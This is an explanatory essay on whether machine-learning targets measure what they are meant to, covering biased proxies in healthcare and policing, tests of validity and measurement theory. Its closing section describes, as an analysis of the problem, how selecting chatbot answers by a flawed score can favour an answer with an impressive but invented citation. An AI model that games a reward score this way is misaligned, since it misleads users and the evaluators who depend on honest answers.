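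Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. Black patients had worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney failure and anaemia, for example. In symbols,

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]

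E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white]

Both results can be true because equally sick patients did not have the same costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. Matching patients on their specific illnesses reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they were getting care later. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The paper suggests other possible causes, including travel, work and child care, patients' distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

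Comparing average costs by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because the Black patients were sicker. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only among equally ill people, and finding it requires a measure of illness.

To see how the shortfall affected the programme, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the cut-off. They replaced the white patient just above it with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

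The swaps behind the 46.5 per cent figure relied on how ill patients turned out to be in the year the algorithm was forecasting. No model could have known that in advance, so the figure doesn't show what a better target would achieve. To find that out, the researchers had to train new models.

### Three targets and one set of patients

The researchers trained three models using the same method, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. For each model, they took the 3 per cent of held-out patients with the highest predictions and calculated the share of each outcome those patients accounted for.

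| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that all three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, while the share of Black patients almost doubled from the top row to the bottom. This slightly understates the difference in performance. The model trained to predict chronic conditions identified about 41 per cent more of them than the model trained to predict cost. That is a large gain for a programme that exists to manage such conditions, and it required changing only one column.

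The table also shows that a model's score on its own target is little help in choosing between targets. If the hospital ranked targets by how well each model found the outcome it was trained on, avoidable cost would rank first at 21.5 per cent and chronic conditions last at 14.8. But a few patients account for a large share of any hospital's costs, whereas chronic conditions are spread across many people, so even a perfect forecast would find a smaller share of the conditions than of the costs among 3 per cent of patients. Comparing models on the same outcome avoids this problem. For each outcome, the best model was the one trained on it, so in this hospital the more faithful target was not too hard to predict.

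The paper also gives reasonable arguments for using cost as the target. The programmes exist partly to save money, and extra attention may save the most for patients with the highest future costs. Sicker patients need and receive more care on average, so cost and need are highly correlated. Costs are also measured well and easy to obtain from insurance claims, whereas health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools.

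The evidence on these programmes weakens the argument about savings. It suggests that they mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have had a better reason to predict avoidable cost than total cost.

Doctors made most of the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected for the poor target only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of the score, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band.

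The enrolled patients had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions. Filling the same number of places strictly by predicted cost would have covered 4.7 per cent, and filling them by predicted conditions would have covered 7.6 per cent. So even selecting patients by the wrong target would have covered more illness than the existing process did, although that process also had to follow eligibility rules that the simulation left out.

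The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same features and training process, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The replication is especially convincing because the company had good reason to hope for a different result.

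### How many patients the choice affects

A hospital persuaded by this could still defend more than one target, such as avoidable cost, chronic conditions or a mixture. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used the synthetic version of hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to examine how many patients would gain or lose a place depending on the target.

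They trained a model fₖ for each of the three targets, put the predictions on a common scale, and combined them:

score(x) = α₁·f₁(x) + α₂·f₂(x) + α₃·f₃(x)

The weights α cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Giving one target all the weight is the same as choosing that target from the original three. For linear regression, the hospital gets the same result whether it mixes the predictions or mixes the targets before training, because the predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels.

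Nearly 5 per cent of patients had an *ambiguous* selection, meaning that some weights would give them a place and others would not. For comparison, the researchers kept a single target and looked at all the linear models that fit it almost as well as the best one. Switching between those models could change about 2 per cent of selections when the target was total cost, and about 1 per cent when it was chronic conditions.

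The five per cent is a share of all patients, most of whom are too healthy to be near a place under any weights. When the hospital had places for a tenth of its patients, somewhat more than half of those selected kept their place under every weighting. The others, perhaps two in five, were selected because of a choice of weights that they probably never heard about. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest measuring how arbitrary a selection is by the proportion of places that are secure. If that proportion is very low, the hospital should think harder about its target or reconsider using a model at all.

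The figures of 5 per cent and 1 or 2 per cent are not quite comparable, because the weights could take any value while the rival models had to fit well. A hospital that had ruled out total cost would have fewer weightings to consider and probably fewer ambiguous patients. The test also used only a subset of the patients and features, to keep the computation manageable.

Mixing targets can favour patients whom neither target favours alone. In an artificial example from the same paper, one target favours young patients and another favours old ones, but some mixtures put middle-aged patients at the top. The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients from the hospital's data, which were 0.95 on chronic conditions and 0.05 on total cost. The patients selected with that mixture still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome, but the weights were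 chosen for racial composition, so a hospital would need separate evidence that they reflect need.

### Strokes that reach the record

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measures both features and targets imperfectly, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the errors. Errors in the target are easier to overlook when it is a diagnosis, which looks like a direct measure of illness, than when it is cost, which is an obvious stand-in for need.

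Their example was stroke. Some of the strongest predictors in the records were ones that any doctor would expect, such as an earlier stroke or a history of heart disease. Others were strange, including accidental injury, screening for colon cancer and acute sinusitis. Nobody thinks that a blocked nose causes strokes. But people who see a doctor about a blocked nose also tend to see a doctor about a numb arm, and the file contains a stroke only if the patient sought care and a doctor recognised it. Leaving aside false diagnoses,

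P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) · P(seeks care | stroke) · P(diagnosis | stroke and seeks care)

Suppose two people each have a 2 per cent chance of a stroke. If the first has one, there is a 95 per cent chance of going to hospital and, once there, a 95 per cent chance of being tested and diagnosed. For the second, both chances are 70 per cent. Their chances of a recorded stroke are therefore about 1.8 and 1.0 per cent. A model that predicted the records perfectly would rate the first person as nearly twice as risky, partly on the basis of features such as a past visit for sinusitis. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to test, they would find even more of the strokes in people like the first and miss more in people like the second.

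In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (2024), Philip and Ozkaya studied emergency departments in Florida, where they inferred missed strokes from what happened to patients later, as is often possible. Doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. A model trained on diagnoses made at the first visit would therefore learn to underestimate Black patients' risk, and testing it against held-out diagnoses from the same departments would not reveal the error.

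The heart attack tests discussed earlier raise the same difficulty. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) concluded in *Diagnosing Physician Error* that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, so patients with less typical symptoms are less likely to have a test result on file. They checked their predictions partly by comparing shifts whose staff tested more patients with those whose staff tested fewer, which gave them some evidence about patients who would have gone untested on the shifts with less testing.

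### X-rays and pain

In these medical examples, records made by professionals understated the illness of people who got less care. A project on knee arthritis instead used the patients' own reports as the target. Radiologists grade the damage visible on a knee X-ray from 0 to 4, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss some of the damage.

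Researchers had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people with knee arthritis or at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each knee's reported pain from the X-ray alone, and tested it on 1,295 people excluded from training. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted pain, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network's prediction for 43 per cent.

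| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologist's grade | Explained by the network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Between people without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Choosing the target by held-out performance would have favoured the radiologist's grade over reported pain. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variance in pain, while a network of the same design trained to predict the grade explained 87 per cent. Radiologists assign the grade by looking at the X-ray, whereas pain depends on many things that no X-ray shows. A team that chose the grade because it was more predictable would have built a model that reproduced the grade very well but missed whatever the grade misses.

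Reported pain is a contaminated measure of damage to the knee, since mood and stress affect it too. The design works because the network's only input was the X-ray. If stress doesn't affect the image, it adds noise to the target but can have little effect on what the network learns. However, an X-ray may reveal a patient's weight or race, which the network could use as a shortcut to predicting pain. The researchers found that the network's predictions were still strongly related to pain, both among people of the same race, income and education and after adjusting for weight, age and clinic.

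The comparison favours the network in one respect, because the researchers both trained and judged it on pain. The training data also mattered. When they removed every Black patient from training, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times when they trained it on sets of the same size that included Black patients. Changing the target therefore helped even without diverse data, but a large part of the improvement depended on combining the new target with diverse data.

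If doctors used the network's prediction instead of the grade, and still required severe pain, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. Nobody has shown that these extra patients would benefit from an operation, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

### Arrests and reported crimes

Arrests depend partly on policing, so many researchers who study courts' risk models have preferred arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. They had some evidence for this, since the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys.

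In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrests with the violent crimes that police forces in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They had data on about 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as either Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender, the reverse of what would be expected if violent arrests exaggerated Black offending.

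| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's recorded assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so there is a large racial gap in the statewide arrest rates. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

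Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, where most victims are also Black. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The records do not show how hard officers tried or who cooperated, so they cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

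The effect on a risk model can be large. Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 40 per cent chance of committing one simple assault in the coming year. At these arrest rates, the person in Memphis has about a 10 per cent chance of being arrested for it and the person in Nashville about 22 per cent. A perfect model of arrests would therefore rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. Such a model will also tend to underestimate the danger from people likely to commit rape compared with people likely to commit assault, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

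The paper did not train a model on recorded offences to compare its rankings. The files do not link incidents by the same offender, so they do not show who offended again. The results also depend on which crimes the police learn about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between race and arrest for assault became very small, and its direction changed with the sample. Arrest is an uneven measure of violence, but a court could not correct it with a single adjustment for race.

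### Finding something to check against

Each of these comparisons needed a second measure, which someone other than the model's builders had already collected for another purpose.

| Construct | Target | Second measure | What the second measure can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health need | Cost | Chronic conditions and test results | Misses illness that nobody diagnosed |
| Stroke | Diagnosis at the first visit | The patient's later records | May miss patients who do not return |
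| Damage to the knee | Radiologist's grade | The patient's report of pain | Includes pain from other causes |
| Violent offending | Arrest | Crimes recorded by police | Misses crimes that nobody reported |

None of these second measures is the construct itself, and some are more independent of the target than others. A radiologist's grade and a patient's report of pain share few sources of error, so when one predicts the other, shared error is unlikely to be the reason. Chronic conditions and costs are less independent, because a patient has to see a doctor for either to be recorded. If Black patients' illnesses were also underdiagnosed, the gap in illness that Obermeyer and colleagues found probably understates the true gap. The test results help with this problem, but they too exist only for patients who were tested.

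The errors found in these comparisons also have a common source. The targets all recorded how an institution responded to someone: what a hospital billed, what a doctor diagnosed or graded, or whom the police arrested. People with the same underlying condition got different responses, and the differences often correlated with facts that a model could learn from its features.

### How typical these failures are

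These comparisons can't show how often targets fail this badly, because researchers tend to look where they suspect a problem, and a hospital that checked its target and found nothing wrong would have little to publish. The comparisons also concentrate on race in the United States, where hospitals and police have a long history of unequal treatment. Their results may not apply to targets without such a history, such as when a pump will break down.

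Some proxies in these cases did fairly well. Arrest rates for murder were high and differed by only six percentage points between the two groups. The hospital's three models each captured between 18 and 22 per cent of avoidable costs, so the choice of target would have made little difference to a hospital interested only in those costs. However, the cost algorithm was not an isolated case, since its target was the industry's usual choice and its flaw appeared again in the manufacturer's national data.

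There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers can expose a bad target only if a second measure exists. Where nobody has recorded one, as with many scores for hiring or creditworthiness, a target could be worse than cost and never appear in a paper.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) instead corrupted labels deliberately. They took seven datasets often used in fairness research, on subjects such as income, credit, crime and medical images. In the training data, they changed a proportion of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, ranging from none to all. Separately, they removed some of the group's cases. They tested the models on unaltered data. Having too few cases from the group did less harm than researchers commonly assume. Biased labels could do much more harm, especially when other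 features revealed group membership, which fits the theorem on adding features.

Because the researchers controlled the damage to the labels, they could be sure that it caused the harm. But they also chose how much damage to do, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such bias is. Even the labels they treated as clean may not be, since one of the datasets, from COMPAS, is about reoffending but records new arrests. Estimating how often real targets fail would require a random sample of systems in use, including the many that nobody has had a reason to suspect, and a second measure for each.

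## Whether validity can be tested when the construct is never observed

Someone who favours predictive performance can admit that targets often fail and still doubt that validity is a separate standard. Researchers found each of the failures just described by comparing the target with another recorded variable, such as chronic conditions or reported crimes. On this view, a claim about validity is only an opinion unless someone can check it against data. Checking it means predicting other variables, and the hospital could have asked for good predictions of those variables in the first place.

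The history of testing gives this challenge some support. Checking convergent validity is much like the older practice of correlating a test with a criterion, which Cronbach and Meehl call criterion-oriented validation, except that a second proxy replaces the criterion.

### A test that an algorithm can fail

Coston replies to half of the challenge with a statistical test of discriminant validity that needs no data on the construct. The test measures how well a model predicts an outcome that it should not be able to predict. Economists use a similar check when they study a new law. They look for the law's supposed effect in the period before it was passed, and if the effect is already there, something else caused it.

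Suppose a law school wants a model to predict which applicants will succeed. Nobody records success itself, so the developer lists *permissible proxies*, outcomes that reflect success reasonably well, such as grades and passing the bar exam. The developer also names an *impermissible proxy*, such as gender or race. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the impermissible proxy might be chronic pain, since doctors would choose the wrong treatment if the tool had learned to detect pain instead. All the outcomes have to be yes-or-no.

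The model stays fixed, but the developer recalibrates its score f(x) separately for each outcome y, using cases set aside for the purpose:

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(A_y · f(x) + B_y))

The constants A_y and B_y convert the same score into a probability of first-year success, of passing the bar exam, or of being white. Without this conversion, a model's scores could appear to contain no information about race only because they were on the wrong scale, even though anyone could recover race from them.

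On fresh cases, the developer then works out the loss for each person and outcome. With one permissible proxy, the quantity of interest is the difference

Δᵢ = (loss on the impermissible proxy) − (loss on the permissible proxy)

and a standard test shows whether the differences tend to be positive. With three permissible proxies, the developer ranks the four outcomes for each person from best predicted to worst. If the model predicted them all equally well, the impermissible one would have an average rank of 2.5. Shuffling each person's losses among the outcomes many times shows how often a higher average would arise by chance.

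The model passes, with the verdict "discriminant", only if it predicts the impermissible proxy significantly worse than the permissible ones. Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant", which is inconclusive because either a flawed model or too small a sample could produce it.

### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on records from the Law School Admission Council. A logistic regression used applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46 per cent of students and the best predicted for 2 per cent, but not for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent. Coston also trained a model with an "adversary", a second network trained to recover race while the first is trained to prevent it. That model did not pass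 for race either. Both models would have passed for race without recalibration.

| Outcome | AUC of the ordinary model | AUC of the model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The verdicts on race need some care, because 93 per cent of the students were white. Someone who knew nothing else about the students could give each one a 93 per cent chance of being white and have an average log loss of 0.25. For grades above the median, the best uninformed guess is 50 per cent, which has a loss of 0.69. Recalibration does not remove this difference, because it gives every model the benefit of the best uninformed guess.

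Coston's result for family income suggests that the problem is real. About 8 per cent of applicants were in the top income category, and the model could barely identify them (AUC 0.54). The model still did not pass, and its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92 per cent of cases, almost exactly the share of applicants outside the top category.

AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. By that measure, the ordinary model predicted race much better than any kind of success, so the worry about it stands. But the model trained to hide race predicted race about as well as it predicted passing the bar exam. Its clear failure on the loss comparison is probably due largely to differences in how common the outcomes are. Dividing each loss by the loss of the best uninformed guess would make the comparison fairer. R² makes a similar adjustment for numerical targets.

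The other application was to COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass for age, though this may partly be because under-25s were a clear minority. For race, the p-value was 0.0255. COMPAS would have passed if race had been the only comparison, but Coston made two and corrected for this by lowering the threshold to 0.025. COMPAS therefore failed for race by only 0.0005, which is too small a margin to support a firm conclusion.

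Even a clear pass on race would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest could still be a poor measure of offending. The data also left out defendants who stayed in jail, though courts use such scores to decide whom to jail. The hospital's cost algorithm might well pass too, if its developer named high cost as the permissible proxy. The test relies on the assumption that the permissible proxies reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does, which people dispute in the case of cost.

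For such reasons Coston calls the test a necessary but not sufficient check. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a model that measured need perfectly could still fail. If need correlated at 0.6 with age but at only 0.5 with next year's hospital admissions, because admissions depend so much on luck, the model would predict age better than admissions. It would then fail the test if age were the impermissible proxy and admissions the permissible one.

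### Estimating the construct from several proxies

Another approach trusts no single proxy and estimates the construct from the way several of them agree. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied it to health need. In its simplest form, each proxy is partly need and partly error:

Yⱼ = λⱼ · Y* + eⱼ

If every variable has a variance of 1, λⱼ is the correlation between proxy j and need, which is just what the hospital wants to know. Nobody observes Y*, but suppose the errors have nothing to do with need or with one another. The correlation between any two proxies is then the product of their λs. Three proxies give three such equations, with the solution

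λ₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

and similarly for the other two. This looks like magic, since it produces a correlation with something that nobody measured.

The invented matrix from the multitrait-multimethod example shows the formula's drawback. The number of chronic conditions correlated at 0.50 with cost and 0.60 with the nurses' scores, and cost correlated at 0.35 with the nurses' scores. The formula gives the middle column of this table.

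| Proxy | Correlation with need if all errors are unrelated | Correlation with need if poor access lowers both conditions and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Cost | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Nurses' scores | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column drops the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A patient who lives far from a clinic has fewer diagnoses on file and also lower bills, and in this column that shared error contributes 0.17 of the 0.50 correlation between conditions and cost. Both columns reproduce the three observed correlations to two decimal places, so data on more patients would not help to choose between them, even though conditions are the best measure of need in one column and the nurses' scores are the best in the other.

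Statisticians call the assumption *conditional independence*:

p(Y₁, Y₂ | Y*) = p(Y₁ | Y*) · p(Y₂ | Y*)

Among patients with the same need, a high value on one proxy does not make a high value on another any more likely. This condition identifies the model, meaning it narrows the possible answers to one.

A fourth proxy makes the assumption partly testable. There are then six correlations and only four unknown λs, so the correlations have to fit a pattern:

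r₁₂ · r₃₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ = r₁₄ · r₂₃

If they don't, at least some of the errors are related. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, develop similar tests for researchers who have several language models label the same texts. Some texts are hard for every model, so the models tend to make mistakes on the same texts. Egami and Shin therefore require the models' errors to be independent only among texts with the same true label and similar observed features, such as length and difficulty. A hospital could do the same by comparing patients who live equally far away and have the same insurance, but this accounts only for causes of shared error that the hospital has recorded.

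Adding more proxies does not help if they all share the same bias. Suppose every proxy reflects illness only after it has reached a doctor. The correlations could fit the expected pattern perfectly, but the hospital would have a good estimate of illness that reaches a doctor, which it would probably mislabel as "need".

Boeschoten and colleagues used the patient data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. They first built a cost-based risk score. To correct it for race, they included race when fitting the model, then treated every patient as Black when making predictions. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The researchers then estimated health from eight proxies: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, and five clinical measurements such as blood pressure. Scoring patients on predicted health largely removed the gap.

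The improvement is encouraging, but it results partly from the test's design, because the number of chronic conditions was both one of the eight proxies and the measure of improvement. Avoidable cost is also part of total cost, so the errors in the two are unlikely to be independent.

The same model can help find a biased proxy. At the same estimated level of health, white patients' costs were about 22 per cent higher than Black patients'. (A table caption in the paper implies the opposite, but the text fits what Obermeyer and colleagues found.) The number of chronic conditions also differed by race among people with the same estimated health. Boeschoten and colleagues seem to have tested the eight proxies one at a time, which means treating the other seven as fair each time. This can reveal a proxy that is biased differently from the rest, but not a bias that all eight share.

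### Equally accurate models that disagree

A team with only one proxy can still learn something about validity by training more than one model on it. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) starts with two thermometers that are both accurate on average but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Because the disagreement is systematic rather than random, it suggests that at least one thermometer is responding to something besides temperature.

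A learned measurement is *stable*, by Žliobaitė's definition, if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every two admissible models m₁ and m₂, every observation o, and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. A model is admissible if it follows the stated training procedure and aims at the same quantity, though it may use another sample or different sensors. The sign ≈ allows for a harmless change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

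In a case study, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer temperature from public air-quality records. Both used humidity, and each also used some chemical sensors that the other did not. The training data came from an early period and the test data from a later one, by which time the sensors' behaviour had drifted. The models had similar average errors and calibration, and they got worse at similar rates when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs, so a developer would have called them interchangeable. But the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature, so a scientist comparing hot days with cold ones could have reached different conclusions depending on the model.

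Two models on one dataset, with sensors picked for the demonstration, cannot show how common this is. Žliobaitė also argues that when two admissible models disagree, neither can be declared valid, because the measurement is not well defined. That seems too strict for temperature, since the records include thermometer readings that show which model is closer on a given day. The argument is more persuasive for need, because the hospital has no direct measurement of it to compare the models against.

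The practical advice is to train several models, measure how far they disagree, and give up a little accuracy for more agreement. A hospital could train twenty models of cost on different sets of features and see which patients' ranks change most. If the models agreed about city patients but not about rural ones, the hospital would know to send its nurses to rural patients first. But all twenty would have learned from the same bills, so they could agree perfectly while measuring access to care instead of the intended construct. Žliobaitė accepts that agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and that an unstable model may still be useful for prediction or ranking.

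### Deciding what counts as contamination

All these checks require someone to say which influences on a measure are illegitimate. This is harder than it sounds, as a set of checks for measures built from text shows. Researchers often turn documents into embeddings and then treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of something social, such as the novelty of a scientific paper. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, object that this is measurement by renaming. Even if an embedding kept the concept c neatly apart from everything else, z, the squared distance between documents i and j would be

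‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

so a paper could look novel because its ideas are new or merely because it is about fish.

They propose a Construct Validity Protocol, in which researchers define the concept, list the likely contaminants, design a measure that reduces them, and then report a fixed set of checks. The checks cover stability (reliability), agreement with an independent measure (convergent validity), overlap with the contaminants (discriminant validity), and prediction of outside outcomes. They also graded 17 influential papers on measuring social concepts from text for such evidence. Eleven fully established reliability, only one fully established convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity. The grades were coarse and covered only what the papers reported, so the researchers behind those papers may have done more checks than they wrote up.

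Li and colleagues also ran two of the checks on a public set of about 54,000 short comments that people had labelled with emotions. Their measure was the probability that a comment expressed gratitude, as estimated by a model from embeddings. It was fairly stable, with agreement of 0.85 (where 1 is perfect) across eight versions that used different embedding models and text processing. The result of the check for contaminants looked much worse. Features meant to capture a comment's topic explained 78 per cent of the variance in the measure, while length and punctuation explained about 2 per cent.

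Much of the 78 per cent may be gratitude itself rather than topic, counted as contamination because of how the researchers separated the two. The "topic" features came from the words in each comment, and people express gratitude largely by writing "thanks". Those features alone predicted the human labels with an AUC of 0.97, and adding the measure raised this to 0.98. The individual mistakes are more informative. One comment that the model classified as gratitude was sarcastic, thanking somebody for being ungrateful. Readers can recognise this error at once because they know what gratitude is.

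### Correlations and theory

The philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron found a similar problem in research on well-being in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They approve of construct validation in principle. As they describe it, a measure should start from a plausible theory of the construct, people's answers should show that it tracks the construct, and its results should fit whatever else is known. But they argue that in practice psychologists concentrate on statistics and avoid the theory.

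For example, the developers of a popular life satisfaction questionnaire took it as supporting evidence that the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they remained and how much they directed their own learning. It is not obvious how strongly satisfaction should correlate with either, or what correlation would have counted against the questionnaire. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* argues more generally that common practices fall short of the risky tests that validity theorists recommend.

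Nearly everything correlates with well-being, so almost any sensible questionnaire can produce plausible correlations. Answers to questions about how people judge their lives correlate more closely with income, while answers about how people feel correlate with being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the questions about judgement because the answers are more sensitive to circumstances such as income. This sensitivity is a reason to prefer them only if income matters more to well-being than respect and friendship do, and the correlations cannot show whether it does. As Alexandrova and Haybron write, "Correlation mongering is no substitute for theory." The reasoning is also circular, because researchers want a measure of well-being partly to find out how much money matters.

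A defender of construct validation can reply that theory enters when researchers decide which correlations should be high, low or absent. Alexandrova and Haybron include this step in their account of how validation is supposed to work, so their objection is to researchers who skip it or leave it vague. The step also answers much of the challenge from those who favour predictive performance. When a model is scored on held-out data, explaining more variance is always better, whereas a correlation can fail a validity check by being higher than expected. For example, if distance from the clinic helps to predict a target among equally ill patients, it improves the model's score but counts against the target as a measure of need.

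### How much of the evidence is predictive

The sceptic is right that claims about what the data should show if a target is valid are predictions, and that they should be tested as rigorously as any others. A hospital could write down its checks in advance, with an expected range for each correlation, and then test those ranges on patients whose records nobody has yet examined. It could apply the same checks to two rival targets, which would make the comparison easier for others to scrutinise than most arguments about validity.

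But the hospital could not get the list itself from a score on held-out data. Two analysts can disagree about the same correlation of 0.3 between a target and income, one reasoning that poverty makes people ill and the other that richer people can pay for more appointments. More data may help them separate these effects, but only after they agree on what counts as illness.

Predictive evidence also cannot decide between explanations that fit the data equally well, as with the two columns of correlations for need. Someone who has watched a clinic at work can still choose between them, because diagnoses and bills come from the same visits, so their errors are very unlikely to be independent. This evidence is not a correlation, but anyone can check it by watching how the records are made. It matters more than any other kind if, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, a valid measure is one that its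 construct causes to vary. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends treating construct validation as the evaluation of theories by how well they explain.

Finally, a measure can be valid for a construct that was the wrong one to measure. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of its construct. Alexandrova and Haybron want validation to cover something close to legitimacy, which they call normative validity. On their view, a measure of happiness should respect what makes happiness important for well-being. Their example is a widely used mood questionnaire whose developers used statistics to shorten a long list of English mood words. The remaining words include "alert" and "attentive" but not "joy", "sadness" or "anxiety". The questionnaire passed the standard statistical tests and may even be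 a reasonable guide to mood. Recognizing what is wrong with the list requires knowing that joy matters more to people than being attentive does.

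## What changes when a system is trained to maximise the target

The hospital's model ranks existing patients, and nobody changes those patients to raise the forecast. Social media companies and chatbot developers, by contrast, predict how each possible post or answer will score on the target, then show people the highest-scoring ones or train a system to produce more like them. A flaw in the target that would barely affect a forecast can then determine what people see.

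### Picking the highest score

Suppose a company's software writes 100 answers to each question and shows users only the one with the highest proxy score. The score is Y = Y* + E, where Y* is the answer's quality and E is random error unrelated to it. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The selected answer will score 3.55 on average, but its quality will average only 1.77, because it is selected partly for its quality and partly because its error is large and positive.

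Random error alone makes the company too optimistic, but quality still rises as the software writes more answers. Now suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an impressive but invented citation, that gives it a score of 8 although its quality is −2.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, random error only | Winner's quality, random error only | Winner's quality, with the trick |
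|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The trick rarely appears among ten answers, so it has little effect. With 1,000 answers, it appears 63 per cent of the time, and when it does, an answer that uses it always gets the highest score. A held-out test on randomly chosen answers would barely reveal the problem, because the trick lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.68.

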